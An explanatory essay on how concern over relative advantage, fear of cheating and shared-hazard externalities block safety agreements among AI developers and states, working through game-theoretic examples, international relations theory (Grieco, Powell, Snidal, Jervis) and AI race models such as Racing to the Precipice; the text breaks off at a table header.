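# When concern over relative advantage blocks cooperation on AI safety

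## How a wish not to fall behind can defeat a safety agreement

Companies that build advanced AI, and the states that host them, may all be better off if they all work more slowly and test their systems more thoroughly, yet they may still fail to agree to do so. One possible reason is concern over relative advantage. An agreement that benefits everyone can also leave one party behind another, and the party that expects to fall behind may prefer no agreement. Scholars of international relations have argued about this problem since the 1980s, and economists and AI researchers now study it in the competition to build the most capable systems.

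In the simplest case, each of two developers could shift staff and computing power from making its models more capable to making them safer, but would lose some speed. If both shifted, neither would gain on the other and both would face less danger of a disaster, yet neither does. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies described this situation in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing, which means slowing the development of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. They wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, signed the statement and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers who slow down together would sacrifice neither commercial advantage nor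 the United States' lead in AI. His argument concerns rank as well as safety, since it treats a joint slowdown as acceptable because the order of the competitors would stay the same.

### Absolute and relative gains in a two-player game

An actor's absolute gain is what it gets from an agreement, and its relative gain is how much more it gets than its rivals. If an agreement brings one company 5 units of benefit and its rival 8, the company has an absolute gain of 5 but a relative loss of 3.

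Game theorists describe such situations by listing each player's choices and the payoff to each player from every combination. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting (refusing to cooperate) whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. In a stag hunt, a kind of coordination game, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, and a hare otherwise. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares separately are both equilibria, and hunters who trust each other can catch the stag without anyone enforcing an agreement.

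Suppose that developers A and B each choose whether to be careful or to cut corners. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A cuts corners** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If each developer wants only to maximize its own payoff, the game is a stag hunt. When its rival is careful, a developer gets 4 by being careful and 3 by cutting corners, so mutual care is stable. Mutual corner-cutting is also stable, because if only one developer became careful, its payoff would drop from 2 to 1.

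Now let each developer count its rival's payoff against its own:

utility = own payoff − r × rival's payoff

The relative-gains weight r is zero for an actor that ignores what its rival gets, and one for an actor that minds a rival's gain as much as an equal loss of its own. If the rival is careful, care is now worth 4 − 4r and cutting corners 3 − r, so cutting corners is better when r > 1/3. If the rival cuts corners, care is worth 1 − 3r and cutting corners 2 − 2r, so cutting corners is better at any weight from zero up. Once r exceeds 1/3, cutting corners is therefore the best choice whatever the rival does.

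| Outcome | A's utility at r = 0 | at r = 1/2 | at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A alone cuts corners | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Both cut corners | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A alone is careful | 1 | −0.5 | −2 |

At r = 1/2 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers prefer mutual care to mutual corner-cutting, but each would rather be the only one cutting corners. The same ordering holds for every weight r between 1/3 and 1, so an agreement would benefit both, but someone would have to enforce it. At r = 1 the two utilities add up to zero in every outcome, because any gain for A relative to B is an equal loss for B, so no agreement can benefit both, however well it is enforced.

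A higher weight r also makes a shared disaster matter less. A loss of L that hits both developers lowers each one's utility by only (1 − r)L, because the rival's loss offsets part of one's own. A shared disaster counts half as much at r = 1/2 and not at all at r = 1. Few governments or companies can be indifferent to a catastrophe merely because their rival suffers it too, so values of r close to 1 are hard to believe when the danger is shared.

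Writers on AI disagree about which game the real competition resembles. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes it as a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, attribute the prisoner's dilemma view to people who want their country to race for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They reject that view, arguing that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but that it is implausible that any opponent is certain to. If each side prefers to race only when the other does, the competition is a stag hunt.

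*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a laboratory version of the race with yet another structure. In a single round, two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn only 1 each, so both do better when both are unsafe. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock. Safety can be the better choice only because unsafe players accumulate risk over the whole race. Two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, while two who are never safe expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Joint safety is therefore better once the chance of disaster passes about 13 percent. In all these works the payoffs are the writers' assumptions, and fairly small changes to them turn one game into another.

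### Relative concern, fear of cheating and the hazard externality

"Competitive pressure" can refer to any of three obstacles, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Concern over relative position can defeat an agreement even when both sides are certain to keep it. Suppose an inspector could guarantee compliance, and the deal gives A 3 and B 6, while each would get 2 without it. If A subtracts r times B's payoff from its own, it values the deal at 3 − 6r and no deal at 2 − 2r. A therefore refuses when r exceeds 1/4, even though the deal would raise its own payoff. Better inspection would not change this, but a more even division would, and B could offer one and still gain.

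A side can fear cheating without caring about its relative position. In the original game, where r = 0, care is A's better choice only if A thinks B is at least 50 percent likely to be careful. A US Treasury objection quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) is of this type: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Martin and Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. The Treasury's worry could remain even if they are right about the payoffs, because in a stag hunt restraint is rational only for a side that expects the other to show restraint too.

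Relative concern also makes distrust more damaging. In the example, mutual care is still stable at r = 0.2, but A must now be 75 percent sure that B will take care before care is the better choice. A wish not to fall behind can therefore defeat an agreement even when it is too weak to make cheating attractive in itself, because it raises the amount of trust the agreement requires.

The hazard externality is the part of the danger from one actor's speed that falls on others and that the actor therefore ignores. Suppose that cutting corners gives a developer a benefit of 1 but adds enough risk of disaster to leave each of two developers 0.8 worse off. The developer gains 0.2 overall, so both cut corners, and each ends up 0.6 worse off than if both had been careful. This happens even though neither distrusts the other or cares about their relative position, because each ignores the 0.8 of harm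 it does to the other.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates this externality from the contest motive, which is the incentive to speed up in order to finish ahead of rivals. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three companies racing for a commercial prize run a 75 percent chance of catastrophe while AI advances from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts. The chance falls to 12 percent when the prize no longer depends on speed, and to 6 percent under a rule that sets one pace for all three to maximise their joint payoff. The difference between 12 and 6 comes from the externality alone. But the two forces multiply each other, so each one's share of the total risk reduction depends on which one Gan removes first.

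A disaster that would harm everyone also gives each firm a selfish reason to be careful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-maximising firms that would both lose all future profits in a disaster. When the risk is high enough, unrestrained racing is no longer an equilibrium, because each firm has too much to lose. The externality is the harm to others that a firm ignores when it considers only its own losses.

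### Wanting to lead and fearing what a leader can do

Some actors may value rank for its own sake, such as a government that wants the prestige of being first. Others care about position because a rival that gets ahead may later coerce them, attack them, or take their customers. These intrinsic and instrumental concerns can look the same in a single negotiation.

A small extension of the example shows how instrumental concern over relative advantage arises. Suppose that, after the race, whoever is ahead can take k units from the other for every unit of lead. Each developer then ends up with its own payoff plus k times the difference between its payoff and its rival's. These totals rank the outcomes as the earlier formula does with r = k/(1 + k), so developers who care only about what they finally hold will behave as if they cared about position. The threshold of r = 1/3 corresponds to k =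 1/2. At that value, a developer that cuts corners alone gets 3, leads by 2 and takes 1 more, which gives it 4, the same as mutual care. If k is higher, mutual care is no longer stable. Laws, defences or treaties that lower k also lower r, but they offer little to an actor that wants first place for its own sake.

A lead that can only harm the laggard, without enriching the leader, discourages care through fear. Cutting corners against a careful rival still yields a payoff of 3, compared with 4 for being careful, so developers are no more tempted to do it. But if the harm lowers a careful developer's payoff against a careless rival from 1 to −1, the developer must be 75 percent sure that the rival will be careful, up from 50 percent, before care is worth the risk. In commercial competition, a lead mostly enriches the leader, because one company gains the customers another loses. A military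 lead can be used either to enrich the leader or to harm the laggard.

Most economic models of AI competition on these lines assume only instrumental concern. Fudenberg and Koh's firms maximise their own profits, which rise with their own capability and fall, less steeply, with the rival's. Gan's companies want the prize and do not care how well others do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead builds the concern in by defining a country's security as its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its opponent's. This has the same form as the utility above, with capabilities in place of payoffs. But the formula leaves out safety, so a country that maximised it would race even with a coefficient of zero, and the result does not show how much rivalry contributes. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, a teaching essay on international relations, has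 a better starting point. It draws on the political scientist Robert Powell to argue that how much states worry about relative gains depends on their security environment and therefore needs to be explained.

### Three conditions and the evidence that bears on them

In the example, k is how far an actor can turn a lead into harm. It is likely to be high under offence dominance, where attacking is easier or cheaper than defending. Decisiveness, or how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning the whole race, also matters. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for its holder to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that losing the race would be far less frightening if the winner had no such advantage, since the losers could resist together and eventually catch up. The usual hope for cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma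 is that the players will meet again and can punish a cheat. A decisive strategic advantage would remove that hope, because its holder could eliminate its rival and face no further rounds.

The number of competitors is a second condition, but its effect differs between theories. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, concluded that relative gains matter much less with more than two states. In Gan's main model, adding companies makes each of them race harder. Snidal's result is about states that weigh one another's gains, while Gan's is about companies competing for a single prize, where each newcomer is another rival.

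Rivals' values can also be more or less similar. Models of AI races represent this as enmity (e), which is how much worse a rival's victory is for an actor than its own. Two companies in one country might see little difference between their victories, while a democracy and an authoritarian state might see an enormous one and would then accept more danger to avoid losing.

Theory and formal models can show which combinations of these conditions are enough to defeat an agreement, but not how large r is in a real boardroom or ministry. Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, disputed which assumptions such models should make. Experiments come closer to measuring r because the experimenter sets the payoffs, so a player who gives up points to stay ahead shows some concern for position. But the stakes are small, and the players seldom run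 companies or governments. Surveys reach more people but record only what they say they would do. Simulated races, with language models or human experts in the leading roles, can present richer situations, but it is uncertain how closely the players resemble the people they stand in for.

Historical cases involve real stakes and real decision-makers, but rivals who refused an agreement usually had several reasons, which makes distrust hard to distinguish from concern over relative advantage. The recent conduct of AI companies and governments is the most direct evidence, and within it, actions that require a sacrifice deserve more weight than statements. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another in September 2026. A company that wants only its rivals to slow down has as much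 reason to endorse a slower pace as one willing to slow down itself.

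## What international relations theory says about relative gains

Political scientists worked out most of these ideas for states decades before anyone applied them to AI developers. Scholars of the realist school trace rivalry between states to anarchy, meaning that no authority above states can protect them or enforce their promises. In the early 1980s, Robert Keohane, Robert Axelrod and other liberal scholars accepted that premise but drew a more hopeful conclusion. They saw cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation and modelled the problem as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. On this view, international institutions could help by making cheating easier to detect and agreements easier to reach.

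### Grieco's claim and formula

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that these scholars had misunderstood realism. A state in anarchy has to worry about partners that cheat, but also about honest partners that grow stronger through the bargain, and an institution that catches cheats does nothing to relieve the second worry. Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on this argument, describes it as the fear that a partner could later turn its larger gain into military or bargaining power.

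Grieco expressed the argument in a formula for a state's utility:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. Grieco took k to be always greater than zero. Collecting the terms gives U = (1 + k)V − kW. Dividing by 1 + k doesn't change how the state ranks outcomes, and it leaves V − [k/(1 + k)]W. This is the utility in the worked example, where r = k/(1 + k). A k of 1 gives an r of 0.5, and a k of 4 gives an r of 0.8.

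No finite k brings r up to 1, so a state that follows Grieco's formula always gives some weight to its own gain. A state that trusts its partner to comply accepts an evenly divided deal at any k, because W − V is zero. It may refuse an uneven deal. For example, A refuses the earlier deal, which pays A 3 and B 6, once k exceeds 1/3.

Grieco's prose and his formula do not quite match. In his prose, states mainly want to keep others from gaining on them, a defensive aim, but his formula also gives a state extra utility for being ahead, because W − V is then negative. If states were purely defensive, k would apply only when the rival was ahead, and the game between careful and careless developers would match the earlier case in which a lead can only harm the laggard. Mutual care would remain stable however high k was, although fear could still prevent it. Purely defensive states therefore need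 reassurance, while states that also value being ahead need someone to enforce the agreement.

Grieco expected k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, to vary from one relationship to another. It is higher between long-term adversaries than between old allies, and higher on security issues than on economic ones. It also rises when a state can easily convert its gains into capabilities, and when it can use those capabilities in other areas of policy. A US–Chinese agreement on advanced AI would rank high on all these counts, since the two are adversaries and the same models can serve both armies and industries. Two American AI companies are commercial rivals, but neither is a military threat to the other. Grieco tested his theory on a case from trade negotiations.

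### Powell's model of trade under the threat of war

If k depends on so many circumstances, k itself needs explaining. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, pointed out that earlier writers had usually traced the disagreement between realists and liberals to different assumptions about what states want. He kept the states' preferences fixed and changed the constraints they faced. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* compares this with how economists treat firms. Economists assume that a monopolist and a firm in a competitive market both maximise profit, and they explain the difference in behaviour by the difference in markets.

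In Powell's model, two states care only about their own total payoffs. They first choose their economic policies, which may leave one with more than the other. They may then fight, and the state that gained more has an advantage. Each state therefore has to consider, when it chooses its economic policy, whether a partner that gains more will later attack it.

The deal that gives A 3 and B 6 can illustrate the point, though the numbers are not Powell's. Suppose whichever side is ahead is sure to win a war, the winner takes 3 from the loser, and both sides also lose something by fighting. Two equal states have even chances, so neither expects to gain from attacking.

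| | War costs each side 1 | War costs each side 4 |
|---|---|---|
| B's payoff if it signs and then attacks | 6 + 3 − 1 = 8 | 6 + 3 − 4 = 5 |
| B's payoff if it signs and keeps the peace | 6 | 6 |
| What B does after signing | Attacks | Keeps the peace |
| A's final payoff if it signs | 3 − 3 − 1 = −1 | 3 |
| A's payoff without a deal | 2 | 2 |
| What A does | Refuses | Signs |

State A refuses the deal when war would do little damage, because its relative loss would then turn into an absolute one, but it signs the same deal with the same partner when war would do great damage. In both cases, A wants the highest final payoff for itself.

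B also loses from the refusal, since it ends up with 2 instead of 6. B would promise not to attack, but A knows that B would have a strong incentive to break the promise once it was ahead. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A more even division would solve it here. If B gave A 1.5 units at the start, each side would have 4.5, and neither would have a lead to exploit.

The threat of war also changes the temptation to cut corners. If the same kind of war can follow the game between careful and careless developers, and fighting lowers payoffs by 1, a developer that cuts corners alone gets 3 from the game, gains 3 from the war and loses 1 to the fighting. Its total of 5 beats the 4 from mutual care, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If fighting lowers payoffs by 4, nobody attacks and the game is still a stag hunt. If fighting lowers them by 2.5, a leader would still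 attack, but cutting corners against a careful rival yields only 3.5, so mutual care is stable. Even then, a developer needs to be about 93 percent sure that its rival will be careful before it risks being careful itself, because a careful developer with a careless rival ends up with −4.5.

Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, returned to Grieco's formula and accepted that it could be a "reduced form", a shorthand for the result of a process that the formula leaves out. He doubted that Grieco understood it this way, because Grieco seemed to hold that every state's utility must include a term for relative gains. Powell's own model shows that the term is unnecessary. The shorthand can also mislead. In the illustration, the damage that B's lead does to A disappears all at once rather than gradually when the cost of war passes 3, because B then stops attacking. A value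 of k inferred from a government's conduct in one military situation may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do when attack becomes harder or easier.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* presents a more radical objection, taken from the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner. When two states divide something of fixed size, such as territory, one state's gain is the other's loss, so every gain is relative regardless of what the states care about. The essay's example is the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the existing state of their disputed border. India gave up some of what it wanted, and any goodwill that followed did not change how the land was divided. The objection applies to only part of a safety agreement. Both sides can benefit from a lower risk of shared disaster, so that benefit is not a fixed sum. How much each side must slow down,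 and from what starting point, is closer to a border dispute, and two governments that both want a slowdown could still fail to agree on those terms.

### Offence, defence and how far a state can safely fall behind

An attacker loses little in a war when the defender is easy to overcome, and Robert Jervis had already connected this to cooperation in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He studied how a state that arms for its own protection can make its neighbours less safe, even if none of them wants a war. To judge whether offence or defence has the advantage, he asked how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack.

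How much a relative loss matters depends on how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. Suppose the rival spends $100 on attack. If 50 cents of defence offsets each dollar, the state is safe with $50, so it can fall well behind without danger. If it takes two dollars, the state needs $200, and its rival, by the same reasoning, then needs $400. They cannot both be safe at once, and each has to treat any gain by the other as a threat. Governments with identical values and ambitions would therefore care little about relative gains in the first case and a great deal in the second.

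Jervis added a second condition, whether a state can tell its rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones. Together the two conditions produce four situations.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones** | The most dangerous case, since each state arms to be safe and so alarms the others | States alarm one another, but can all be fairly safe at once |
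| **Rivals can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can show their intentions, but an aggressor may still attack and the others get some warning | The safest case |

Geography, technology and beliefs affect both conditions. Jervis noted that European governments expected quick offensive victories before the First World War and then found that defence had the advantage. A belief that offence has the advantage can prevent an agreement even if it is mistaken. Whether AI favours attackers is disputed, so governments have to judge for themselves. Preparations can also be hard to tell apart in AI, because the same chips can be used for safety research or to train a more capable model, and an outsider may find it hard to know which a developer is doing.

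Jervis also used the prisoner's dilemma to identify the conditions that favour cooperation. States cooperate more readily when being exploited does them little harm, exploiting others gains them little, mutual cooperation benefits them greatly, mutual refusal harms them badly, and each expects the other to cooperate. A shared hazard such as an AI disaster favours cooperation by making mutual refusal more harmful. But when offence has the advantage over defence, exploiting others is more tempting and being exploited is more harmful, so an actor might accept that the hazard is real and still decline to slow down.

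### Snidal's argument that numbers dilute the problem

Powell explained why concern over relative gains varies, while Snidal took the concern as given and asked how much it impedes cooperation. He found that with two states it does impede cooperation, and that it gives a reason to treat international politics as a prisoner's dilemma. The concern matters much less if the game in absolute payoffs is not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with.

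Repeated play illustrates the difference. Suppose two players cooperate until one defects, then never cooperate again. The table shows how high the chance of another round must be, after each round, for cooperation to last. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The stag hunt is the game between careful and careless developers.

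| Relative-gains weight | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 50% | 0% |
| r = 1/2 | 78% | 33% |
| r = 1 | 100% | 100% |

At r = 1/2 the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, but a mild one in which a modest prospect of future dealings can sustain cooperation. Whether the race to build advanced AI is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma in absolute payoffs therefore matters even if the competitors care about rank, though the difference disappears as r approaches 1.

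Snidal's better-known result is that concern over relative gains has less effect as the number of states grows. For example, say a deal gives you 10 and your partner 15, and anyone outside the deal gets nothing. Your utility is your own gain minus r times the average gain of all the other actors.

With two actors, the average gain of the others is 15. Your utility is 10 − 15r, so you reject the deal if r is above 2/3. With five actors, the average is 15 divided by 4, or 3.75. Your utility is then 10 − 3.75r, so you accept at any r up to 1. Three actors are enough for that, since the average is then 7.5. The deal still puts you 5 behind your partner, but 10 ahead of everyone who did not sign.

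Refusing a deal also achieves less in a larger group. With two states, refusing denies the rival its gain of 15. With five, the rival may sign the same deal with another state, so it still gains 15 and you gain nothing. You would then be better off signing at any value of r.

All of this depends on taking the average. If a government worries mostly about one rival, the presence of other states does little to make cooperation easier. If 90 percent of its concern is about its partner in the deal, its utility is 10 − 13.5r, and it refuses when r is above about 0.74, even if there are a hundred other states. Snidal accepted a version of this point, writing that relative gains may still affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are the most central actors. That may be true of AI, where officials in Washington and Beijing worry about each other far more than about anyone else.

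### The objections of Grieco and Mosher

Grieco answered both models in the 1993 exchange. He objected that Snidal had chosen assumptions that let him avoid the realist argument. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other important reasons for states to be sensitive to relative gains. Bargaining power is a plausible example. A state can fear that a stronger partner will dictate terms in the next negotiation even if war between them is unthinkable, and making war more destructive would not remove that fear.

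Powell replied by discussing what different assumptions about preferences and constraints are useful for. Snidal offered another proof, intended to show that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions that troubled Grieco. Both presented their work as part of a theory that would draw on realism and liberalism and pay attention to context. Powell's position seems more useful for AI because it focuses on things outsiders can investigate, such as whether a lead would allow an attack and what the attack would cost, whereas knowing k alone doesn't show how to change it. Grieco's warning about overlooking other sources of concern still applies, though, because a treaty that dealt only with military danger could fail over commercial or political fears.

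A decade later, Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, challenged Snidal's result on other grounds. He argued that states care about percentage gains, not differences in absolute amounts, and that new states now appear mainly when an existing state breaks up, as the Soviet Union did. Under these assumptions, he found many conditions in which concern over relative gains still inhibits cooperation as the number of states increases.

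A deal that gives both sides the same absolute gain can still be uneven in percentage terms. Suppose that a leader has 100 units of capability, a laggard has 20, and an agreement adds 10 to each. The difference between them remains 80, so a leader that counts absolute gaps has no reason to object. But the leader has gained 10 percent and the laggard 50 percent, and the leader's advantage has shrunk from 5 to 1 to about 3.7 to 1. An AI leader that cares about ratios might therefore refuse to share a safety technique that helps everyone by the same amount. Mosher's point about breakups applies less well to AI, since new AI companies usually start small and do not take half of an existing rival with them.

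### Why outsiders reverse the effect of numbers

In the trade illustration, additional actors help cooperation because they get nothing from the deal. They hinder cooperation on a pause in AI development because its main benefit, a lower risk of disaster, reaches everyone, while its main drawback, lost progress, falls only on those who sign.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that two of five actors sign a pause. All five gain 3 from the lower shared risk, but each signer loses 2 in progress, so a signer nets 1 and an outsider nets 3. Each signer compares its gain with the average gain of the other four actors, which is (1 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 2.5. Its utility is 1 − 2.5r, and it refuses when r is above 0.4. If the two signers were the only actors, each signer's utility would be 1 − r, and it would accept at any r below 1.

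| Number of actors | Trade deal: you refuse when r is above | Pause by two actors: a signer refuses when r is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 3 | never, up to r = 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | never, up to r = 1 | 0.40 |
| 10 | never, up to r = 1 | 0.36 |

With still more outsiders the threshold for the pause keeps falling, but never below 1/3. The first outsider does the most damage.

The result in this example does not depend on counting a rival's safety against oneself, which may seem odd because surviving a disaster does not make a rival more dangerous. Everyone receives the same 3 from the lower risk, so the gap between any two actors depends only on the progress that signers give up and outsiders keep. A signer that cared only about falling behind in capability would therefore refuse at the same point.

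Bringing in the outsiders makes a large difference. Suppose each signer's restraint lowers everyone's risk by 1.5, which gives the 3 above with two signers.

| Signers out of five | Gain per signer | Gain per outsider | A signer prefers no pause when r is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 5.5 | – | 1 |

The last column compares a pause with no pause, which is the relevant comparison if the agreement collapses whenever someone refuses. If the others would keep pausing, a signer that leaves recovers 2 in progress and loses only 1.5 in safety, a net gain of 0.5 even when r is zero. Economists call this free-riding, and it severely limits agreements in theories of climate policy. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* (Eichner and Pethig, 2013) notes that in the basic model no more than three countries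 sign a self-enforcing agreement. Relative concern makes free-riding more attractive because leaving also makes everyone else 1.5 worse off. At r = 0.4, this raises the value of leaving from 0.5 to 1.1.

A pause would be more like the trade deal if it came with a benefit reserved for its members. If that benefit gave each of the two signers one extra unit, a signer would net 2 and the others would gain 2.75 on average. The point of refusal would rise from 0.4 to about 0.73.

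How much the outsiders matter also depends on how far behind they are. The calculation gives all four others equal weight, which is reasonable only if any of them could use the signers' lost time to overtake them. If the three outsiders are years behind, the two leaders may reasonably ignore them and watch only each other, and each then values the pause at 1 − r. An outsider close enough to catch up during the pause would lower the threshold again, to 0.5 if the signers gave it as much weight as they give each other.

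## One-decision models of an AI race

A developer in an AI race chooses how much safety to give up for speed, whereas actors facing a trade deal or a pause can only sign or refuse. The developer's best choice depends on how much safety its rivals give up. In the simplest formal models, all competitors make this choice once, at the same time. The modeller then works out who wins and how likely the winner's system is to cause a disaster.

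### A race between teams that trade safety for speed

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, first released the paper as a technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels don't affect the danger.

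| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI works | 1 |
| Another team wins and that team's AI works | 1 − e |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

Enmity, e, runs from 0 to 1. At 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The other important parameter, µ, is the largest possible gap in capability between teams. Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by 1, so if µ is 1, a reckless team can make up for any lack of capability. If µ is 10, recklessness can make up for only a tenth of the largest gap.

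Despite its name, enmity need not involve hostility. A company that cares only about profit and expects to earn nothing if it loses has an e of 1. Suppose instead that the winner gets 1, the runner-up gets 0.5, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. If the relative-gains weight r is zero, e is 0.5. If r is 1/4, e is about 0.71, and if r is 1/2, e reaches 1. Concern over relative position raises enmity, but so does a prize that goes mostly to the winner, so the cause cannot be inferred from e alone.

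### Safety when nobody knows who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues first suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would succeed. Under this assumption, all teams face the same decision, and in equilibrium they all choose the same safety level s.

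To find that level, suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, whatever the number of teams. Winning is worth s to it, because its AI works with probability s, and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the cut brings an expected benefit of εse/µ. The cut also has a cost. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail by ε, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the two are equal:

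se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). Teams gain by cutting safety down to the equilibrium level, below which a victory is so likely to end in disaster that a better chance of winning is not worth the extra risk.

| Chance of disaster at µ = 1 | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 50% | 80% |
| e = 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

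Enmity (e) and the number of teams enter the formula only as a product, so four teams with an e of 0.5 are as dangerous as two teams with an e of 1. Extra teams add danger because each team is less likely to win, which makes its own recklessness less likely to matter. A team in a field of five expects to win one time in five, so cutting corners adds only a fifth of the risk it would add if the team were certain to win. Snidal's more hopeful result about the number of participants does not apply to this race.

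An enforced safety agreement would help every team. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which adapts the model to companies, gives a team's expected payoff as its 1/n chance of winning times the safety level s, plus the chance that another team wins times (1 − e)s. The payoff is therefore proportional to s. With five teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, each team expects 0.04 in equilibrium but would expect 0.2 if all were completely safe, with the same chance of winning. However, each team could do better by breaking the agreement, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

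### What teams do when they know capabilities

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', the equilibrium safety level is c/(e(n − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Capable teams are careful because they will probably win anyway. Weak teams take the most risk because they seldom win and so seldom suffer the consequences.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the result depends on the leader's margin over the second team. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the second team must lower its own safety to just below 0.2 to overtake it, and winning would then be worth about 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4, which is also 0.2, so the second team has no reason to try. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would lower its own and overtake it. In general, the highest safety level the leader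 can choose without being overtaken is its margin divided by e.

| Chance of disaster at µ = 1 | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, and Armstrong and colleagues called the danger of knowing more an information hazard. Whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends on e and µ. With two teams, an e of 1 and a µ of 4, the chance of disaster is 8 percent if capabilities are private and 23 percent if they are public. Private knowledge leads to a reckless winner only if every team is weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows, while public knowledge does so whenever the top two teams are close, which remains fairly common.

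Lower enmity always reduces the danger, but with private knowledge the reduction may be small. With two teams and µ = 1, an enmity (e) of 0.1 still leaves a 39 percent chance of disaster. The danger remains because a very weak team loses almost nothing by cutting corners, a slightly stronger team then cuts corners to stay ahead of it, and so on up to the strongest teams.

Private knowledge also produces the one exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. With enmity at e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. When µ is high, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. At e = 0.5, five teams become safer than two only once µ passes about 3.8, where the chance of disaster is only about 5 percent. At e = 0.1, five teams become safer while the chance of disaster is still about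 26 percent, so the exception matters more among rivals who do not much mind losing to each other.

### How much a small lead decides

In all these cases the highest score wins for certain, however narrow the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that rule with one that leaves room for luck. Two states compete, with capabilities, safety levels and payoffs as before, and a state's chance of winning depends on its lead in score:

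chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

Here exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness. At m = 0, each state has an even chance regardless of its score. As m rises without limit, the rule approaches the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

The table applies their formula to two states that know nobody's capability, with e = 1 and µ = 1.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Chance of disaster |
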